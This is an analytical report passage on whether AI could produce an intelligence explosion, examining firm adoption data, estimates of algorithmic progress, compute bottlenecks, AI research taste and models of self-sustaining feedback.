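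A later project had a clearer measure of success, the cost of producing a protein. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, that cost had fallen by about 40%. These experiments suited automation because each one was small, quick and easy to score. Crop trials that last a season and studies that follow patients for five years lack these advantages.

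For most scientists, AI has so far sped up the work before the experiment. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. For someone working 45 hours a week, that would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. The survey figures are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A larger backlog can also be useful if the best hypotheses are easy to pick out.

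Picking out the hypotheses worth testing takes expert time. Celik (2026) writes in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI can produce a hypothesis, a method and an interpretation in minutes, but an expert needs much longer to evaluate them. Researchers may also feel that they understand AI-assisted work better than they do. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that choosing which ideas to pursue becomes the central problem once ideas are easy to produce. A laboratory should weigh how plausible each idea is, what it costs to test, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. AI agents in Google's Co-Scientist debated and ranked biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still decided which ones to test in the laboratory.

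Choosing better hypotheses to test can help a laboratory as much as adding equipment. If a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a month and 1% are correct, it finds one a month. If AI ranks them well enough that 5% of those tested are correct, the same laboratory finds five. Simulation can also replace some tests, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did for many studies of protein structure. More equipment helps when the tests are independent. A laboratory that can run ten week-long tests at a time needs 100 weeks to test 1,000 candidates, while one that can run 100 at a time needs ten weeks. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten week-long experiments take ten weeks however much equipment the laboratory has.

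### What firms report

Most firms had adopted AI by early 2026 without seeing much change. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year.

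AI can greatly speed up particular tasks and still have only a small effect on a firm. Suppose half of a company's employees use AI for a tenth of their working hours and finish that work twice as fast. The company saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of its total hours. It sells more only if the employees put that time to good use and no other step holds them back. A software team that writes code faster, for instance, may wait longer for a security review.

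National statistics have been stronger, with American output per hour growing at an annual rate of about 5% in the third quarter of 2025, more than double its long-run average. One quarter is weak evidence, because the figures are erratic and reflect much besides AI. The executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so their answers are better evidence that adoption is slow than that current AI has little to offer.

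### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. That spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, so they expect the transformation to take decades.

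Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar reorganisation. They also argue that test scores are a poor measure of usefulness, because a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. They expect safety concerns to slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

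The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading faster than earlier technologies, partly because people could use it without waiting for their employers. AI also runs on computers that firms already own. The comparison with electricity is weakest here because a motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could rewrite a firm's software, retrain its staff and take over whole jobs, which would remove much of the work of adopting it.

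Competition could also speed up automation. Forethought argues that once one company in a competitive industry has automated its work, the others will find it hard not to follow. A firm worried about its secrets could have an AI company train a model on its data for its exclusive use. Forethought acknowledges that AI would learn more slowly this way than if firms pooled their data, and that employees may resist being replaced. New firms built around AI would not need to reorganise, but they would need time to grow. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year would take almost six years to reach half.

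The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will still have to fit AI into their work or AI will become able to adapt to the work on its own. The executives' answers describe AI that people have to fit in. On freelance projects, AI has begun to look more able to work independently, but it still fails more often than it succeeds.

Slow adoption elsewhere would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can use their models for their own research even if other firms don't use them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI developers also need feedback from real use, which is similar to Reed's objection about missing practice. That objection is weaker for AI research, where the company itself is the real user, than for medicine or manufacturing. Even in AI research, a capable model may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or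 slow adoption could keep people doing work that AI can do equally well at the same cost, and a government could require human approval for as long as voters wanted it.

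## Better algorithms and the computing power needed to find them

An AI company can adopt a better algorithm without waiting for new robots, clinical trials or power lines. If better algorithms alone could keep raising capability, shortages of chips, electricity and money would do little to slow an intelligence explosion. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and some of the most valuable ones gave their full benefit only in very large training runs.

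### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 and an equally capable one took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2025, efficiency rose fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

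Companies rarely use their newest methods to rebuild an old model, so most estimates are indirect. Epoch AI starts from the rise in the capability of leading models, works out statistically how much of it came from larger training runs, and attributes the rest to better software:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = growth in effective compute / growth in actual compute

Suppose the old methods would have needed 24 times as much compute to produce this year's models as they needed for earlier ones. If developers actually used only eight times as much, the remaining factor of three is algorithmic progress.

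Economists measure productivity in much the same way. They subtract the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output and call the remainder productivity. Such a remainder includes everything that nobody measured separately, so estimates of algorithmic progress usually also include the effects of better training data and mistakes in the compute figures. If developers in the example had really used only four times as much compute, algorithmic progress would have been sixfold instead of threefold.

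### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared how well hundreds of language models predicted text. In 2024 they estimated that algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold in about a decade. Parker Whitfill has since argued that this total may be ten times too high, because models trained with more compute also tended to use better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Spread over a decade, a tenfold correction would lower the annual gain only from 2.8-fold to about 2.2-fold.

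*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the effects of individual inventions and can account for a 3,360-fold gain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a narrower estimate, which covers only progress with the amount of data and model size held fixed.

Estimates based on predicting text leave out most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) covers the whole training process because it compares models by their test results. Its estimate is about twice the 2024 estimate. A forum post, *catch up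 algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates how fast later developers catch up with a capability that a leading model has already reached, and its figure is ten times higher again.

| Estimate | What it compares | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Combined effect of known inventions | 2.1-fold |
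| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute needed to match GPT-2's loss | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction across hundreds of models | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Test results | About 6-fold |
| Forum post on catching up | Later models that match an earlier leader | Up to 60-fold |

One commenter on the forum post thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. The company with the strongest model has nothing better to copy, so the rate of catching up is weak evidence of how fast that company could improve its own model.

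The falling price of a given test score is a separate measure, and the same commenter found a fall of 16- to 26-fold a year plausible. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the falling cost of running models to market forces and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. A company can also lower the price by overtraining a small model, which uses more training compute.

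### Anthropic's training runs

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a leading company used. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of this information about his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

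Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same disclosure on social media and said that many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

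If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, they underestimated the quality of its algorithms. They may still have been right about how fast the algorithms improved. If their compute estimates were three times too high for every model, old and new, their estimate of the growth rate would still have been correct.

According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models still used less than 10^26 FLOP. Opus 4.6 was one of them, according to a guess in the reply to backslashN, but METR measured its time horizon at about 12 times that of Sonnet 3.7. xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller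 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

OpenAI has also published its pretraining losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss alone doesn't show how much of this came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs and better data. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a model trained on more programming material might improve more on this test than on other text.

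### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate effects had multiplied, the modern model would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced after 2017, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other inventions they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold at this scale.

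In a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach the better loss of 2.5. The Transformer's advantage was scale-dependent, meaning that it grew with compute. The combined improvements to Transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size.

The gain from the Chinchilla rule also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and others had advised developers to increase data more slowly than model size. Their rule worked about as well as Chinchilla's at the scale of their own experiments, but it wasted more and more compute as training runs grew.

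Extending these results to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the total. For a training run as small as 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better chips over ten years.

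The 352-fold figure is uncertain, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and a small error in the trend grows over such a long extrapolation. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Other research suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted dividing a model into experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, though Forethought concedes that nobody has shown this dependence conclusively.

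### Why progress could stall if compute stopped growing

Suppose researchers invent one new method and then have no more ideas. The method's advantage over the old one doubles each time compute quadruples, and compute quadruples every year for three years.

| Year | Compute | Advantage over the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 16 | 8-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 16-fold |
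| 4, after compute stops growing | 64 | 16-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency appears to double every year for three years, although nobody has invented anything. This apparent progress stops as soon as compute stops growing. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts Transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

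A software intelligence explosion would have to happen with roughly constant compute, so forecasts that assume the historical rate of algorithmic progress may be too high. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months in runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the invention of the Transformer, a gain that can't be repeated.

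The argument doesn't show that progress must stop, because a company whose compute levelled off could still discover new methods that work at its current scale. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute opens up a new set of possible improvements, so an explosion that began with far more compute than today's might find many that are out of reach now. Large gains are also easier to recognise. Even a poor version of a method that is potentially a thousand times better might be a hundred times better, which researchers would be unlikely to miss. Past progress is therefore weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve at constant compute, and the true rate could be higher or lower than it suggests.

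Anthropic's experience is evidence against a strict version of the stall, since it made much better models while most of its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But its total compute kept growing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went to serving customers, and some went to the experiments that made smaller runs sufficient.

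### What research compute pays for

Researchers compare ideas by training many small models, then repeat the promising experiments with larger models to check that the gains hold. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Researchers also use compute to generate training data and test finished models.

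The final training runs of released models can take up a small part of the compute a company uses for research. Epoch AI has estimated that they took about 10% of OpenAI's in 2024.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it divides its compute. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

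The compute a company needs for experiments depends on how small those experiments can be. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the compute for one full-sized run is enough for 1,000 tests. If only tests near full size are reliable, it is enough for one, and each test needs ten times as much compute with every tenfold increase in the size of leading models. Scale-dependent methods are therefore hard to find, since a small test may show little benefit or even a loss.

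### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A larger workforce could plan its experiments more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. But even a million brilliant researchers might have to wait for the same few large experiments. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output.

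The difference is enormous when AI multiplies the workforce. Suppose that researchers and experimental compute start out equally important, and compute stays fixed. The standard formula gives these increases in total research effort:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
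| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is one and software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, 1,000 times as many researchers with the same compute would make progress about 45 times as fast. Tadepalli adds that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute.

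In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation combined estimates of a company's staff, wages, training compute and chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily they could replace staff with compute.

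The first version of the model treats all research compute alike. Compute per employee rose steeply as the relative price of compute fell, which gives σ = 2.58. On this evidence, compute and researchers are good substitutes, and a software explosion is plausible.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the leading models, on the assumption that larger models need larger tests. Leading models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

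The weakest part of the study is its measure of experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies about nine times as much compute outside the final training runs as in them, though the two sources may categorize compute differently. The method depends only on changes in compute, so using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant. But if companies shifted compute towards experiments over the decade, both results could be wrong.

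The second result is especially fragile. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run exactly a third of a full-sized experiment each year, so the data contain no variation in how many experiments companies can run. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

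The study therefore leaves open whether compute would stop a software explosion, but it shows that the answer depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they predict it well, automated researchers can do a great deal with a fixed supply of chips. AI could also change the answer by becoming better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments, a possibility the historical data can't capture.

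### AI that chooses better experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses eight new, open-ended AI research problems to test how well models choose experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 or 120 hours in total.

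Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, meaning it could reach the experts' score with less than half as much, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight. The human standard was also lower than it would have been if all 24 experts had tried every problem, because each problem had only three experts on average.

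This result weakens the compute objection even if researchers and experiments are strict complements. A company that learns as much from one experiment as it used to learn from 2.3 effectively has 2.3 times as many experiments. By comparison, a year of new chips increased the world's computing capacity 2.6-fold.

One such gain would speed up research, but research would keep accelerating only if taste kept improving. Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the newer rate, a fixed supply of chips could do 16 times as much after a year. However, the models' final scores have not accelerated and still double every 14.6 months. The two measures probably diverge because extra computing adds little late in a project, so a small improvement in the score can equal the effect of a lot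 of extra computing.

TasteVal's experiments are also tiny. An H100 running for forty hours at its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions of the past decade showed only a fraction of their benefit in small tests. An AI system could be excellent at improving small models and still need large experiments to find the next invention of that kind. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether AI can predict which small-scale gains will hold at larger scales.

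TasteVal also supplied each problem in advance, whereas a research team has to decide what to work on, and models seem weaker at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. A company that pursues the wrong question still wastes compute, even if it runs the experiments efficiently.

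## When self-improvement would sustain itself

An AI system that chooses better experiments speeds up the search for better algorithms, but each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or compute. Even if AI did all of the research, its progress could keep slowing if new ideas became scarce quickly enough.

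### The strength of the feedback

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. The speed at which A improves then depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^E

Here k sets the starting pace and E is the total strength of the feedback. If A is 1% higher, A improves about E% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage improvement per year:

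growth rate = k × A^(E−1)

If E is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If E is 0.8, a tenfold gain in A reduces the growth rate to 10^(−0.2), or 63%, of its old value. If E is 1.2, the same gain raises the growth rate to 158% of its old value. The table shows the effect of E when the first doubling of A takes a year.

| E | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
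|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% of the old rate | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 158% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make A about 1,000 times as large. If E is 1.2 and the first doubling takes about a year, each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so in this idealised equation infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. The early years would look fairly ordinary, because the second doubling would take more than ten months. Progress can also continue when E is below one, because AI companies can keep adding researchers and compute every year, as they have done so far to sustain algorithmic progress.

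### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

Two kinds of feedback make up E. Existing algorithms affect the search for new ones directly, because they give researchers better tools but also use up the easiest ideas. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes more research. The second kind is a chain, and its strength is the product of the links:

E = d + a × b × c

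Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The direct effect is d, which economists have found to be well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The other three measure how much research effort speeds up discovery (a), how much AI capability adds to research effort (b), and how much algorithmic efficiency adds to capability (c). As long as d is below one, E exceeds one whenever:

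[a / (1 − d)] × b × c > 1

The factor in square brackets is the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. For example, if a and d are both 0.5, the return is one, and the condition holds whenever b × c is greater than one.

### The calibration

Nobody can observe a and d separately, but we can estimate their combination, the return to research, from past growth. When algorithmic progress has been steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of about one (ln 3 / ln 3).

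They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many standard tests. Comparing models, they find that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so one point takes roughly 15% more compute. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. On a logarithmic scale of capability, that makes c about 6.5.

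The remaining factor, b, is the one with almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large it would have to be:

1 × b × 6.5 > 1, so b > 0.15

For self-improvement to sustain itself, each ECI point would have to raise research output by about 15%. Gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and with a return of one, research effort has to grow by the same percentage to keep progress from slowing. If the new model supplies that extra effort, progress can continue without more people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

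The observed gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. The product of the three factors was therefore about 0.56 at most.

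Even the 9% is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and because research also needs compute.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and the speed of algorithmic progress alone could reverse it. They cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for the whole training process. If research effort still grew threefold a year, the threshold would change as follows:

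| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research output needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, a 9% gain per point would already be enough for self-improvement to sustain itself. But research effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort grew as fast as efficiency, the return would still be one.

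The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, recent models added 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Salvaggio reports that in November, after this calculation, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

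Other assumptions make the threshold too low. Many algorithms work best in large training runs, so with compute held fixed, better algorithms might raise capability less than extra compute did in the past. If they raised it half as much, the necessary gain would double to about 31% per point. The calculation also combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. If extra AI labour cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, b will fall as that labour becomes abundant.

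A second route to b relies on spending instead of surveys. From an older study of the trade-off between training and running models, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. The benefit to research as a whole then depends on how much of the budget goes to running them:

b = 0.15 to 0.3 × share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers

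A company would have to spend at least half of its research budget, and possibly all of it, on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15. AI-driven research used 12% of research compute in July 2026. If Anthropic's share of spending on it was similar, the loop was between four and nine times too weak to sustain itself. This is weak evidence because the 15–30% comes from a 2023 study, which predates today's agents, but it doesn't rely on engineers judging their own productivity.

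### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires AI to improve only at discovering better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic progress could accelerate while growth in AI's usefulness elsewhere slowed.

Suppose that E is 1.2, but that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the share of further improvement that carries over to broad capabilities by 0.3%. After a tenfold gain, algorithms would be improving at 158% of the old rate, but that share would have fallen to half its old level, so broad capabilities would be growing at only 79% of their old rate. This could happen if most other jobs required training data that better algorithms could not supply.

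Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still have large effects, because it would probably include much of programming and mathematics, where computers can check results easily. It might also broaden if a system, in the course of improving its test scores, discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with nearly every kind of work.

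### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also be real and still end quickly, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model training much more than others. Under Amdahl's law, applied here to algorithms, the parts that AI doesn't improve limit the total gain. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the resources, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Cutting that part's resource use tenfold makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Cutting it to zero makes the process twice as efficient, and AI can then do no more until it starts improving the other part.

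Self-improvement can also stall where there is little room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half of its theoretical speed, engineers can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where testing is cheap, such as in making finished models run faster. Designing a new kind of network is harder to test and may benefit less. An observed acceleration would therefore be stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion if it also appeared in the slower and more expensive parts of AI research.

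Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes these spurts with a number borrowed from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement adds more to later research than the increasing difficulty takes away:

reproduction number = gain passed on to later research / rate at which research gets harder

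Burtsev measures progress on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the limit of current methods. In his main example, the rate at which research gets harder is 2/(1 − x), where x is the progress so far. If the gain passed on stays at 3, the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when x is 1/3 and 0.75 when x is 1/2. The explosion therefore ends long before the limit, unless someone invents methods with a higher limit.

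Fast progress alone doesn't show which side of the threshold a company is on. In Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more compute produces gains faster but also uses up easy ideas faster, so the reproduction number stays the same. A company can therefore advance rapidly without any self-amplification, or cross the threshold before anyone notices faster progress.

Measuring one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from their rival's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Published research, shared software and staff who change jobs all spread improvements between companies.

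### Generation time

The equation at the start of this section treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain helped with the next one immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with its successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 60% as long as the last. The generations take 12, 7.2, 4.3, 2.6 and 1.6 months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many is:

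12 / (1 − 0.6) = 30 months

Capability would become infinite by month 30 even if each generation added the same amount. But generation times have to shrink fast enough. If the nth generation took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), generation times would approach zero, but their total would grow without limit and no singularity would occur.

If each generation takes at least a month, the first five in the example still take about 28 months, but after that there are only 12 a year, so capability never becomes infinite. If each generation doubles capability, it would then grow about 4,000-fold a year. That exponential growth would be so fast that the one-month minimum would hardly reassure anyone worried about losing control of AI.

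Some minimum time per generation seems very likely. Ord points out that improving the software around a model can take seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth would start exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, become exponential again at a machine pace, and then level off.

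The delay also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

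Ord's analysis weakens any forecast, for or against an explosion, that relies on today's feedback strength. Whether growth ever reaches infinity depends on its whole future path, and a value of E measured over one year covers only a small part of that path. Ord still counts a value above one as some evidence for an explosion and a value below one as some evidence against it. Growth rates can also keep rising without leading to a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

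The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model could do every kind of task in METR's collection without failing. This would not mean the model was infinitely intelligent, because it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to conclude that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI's output bring much smaller gains in progress, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

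Naam's figure is much more pessimistic than the one above, where a product of 0.56 means the loop has to become only 1.8 times stronger. A disagreement over how much AI raises research productivity could account for the difference. If AI had made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 ECI points, instead of four times, the loop would be five to ten times too weak. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop 3.5 to seven times too weak. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible for models up to early 2026, particularly since self-reports tend to be too high.

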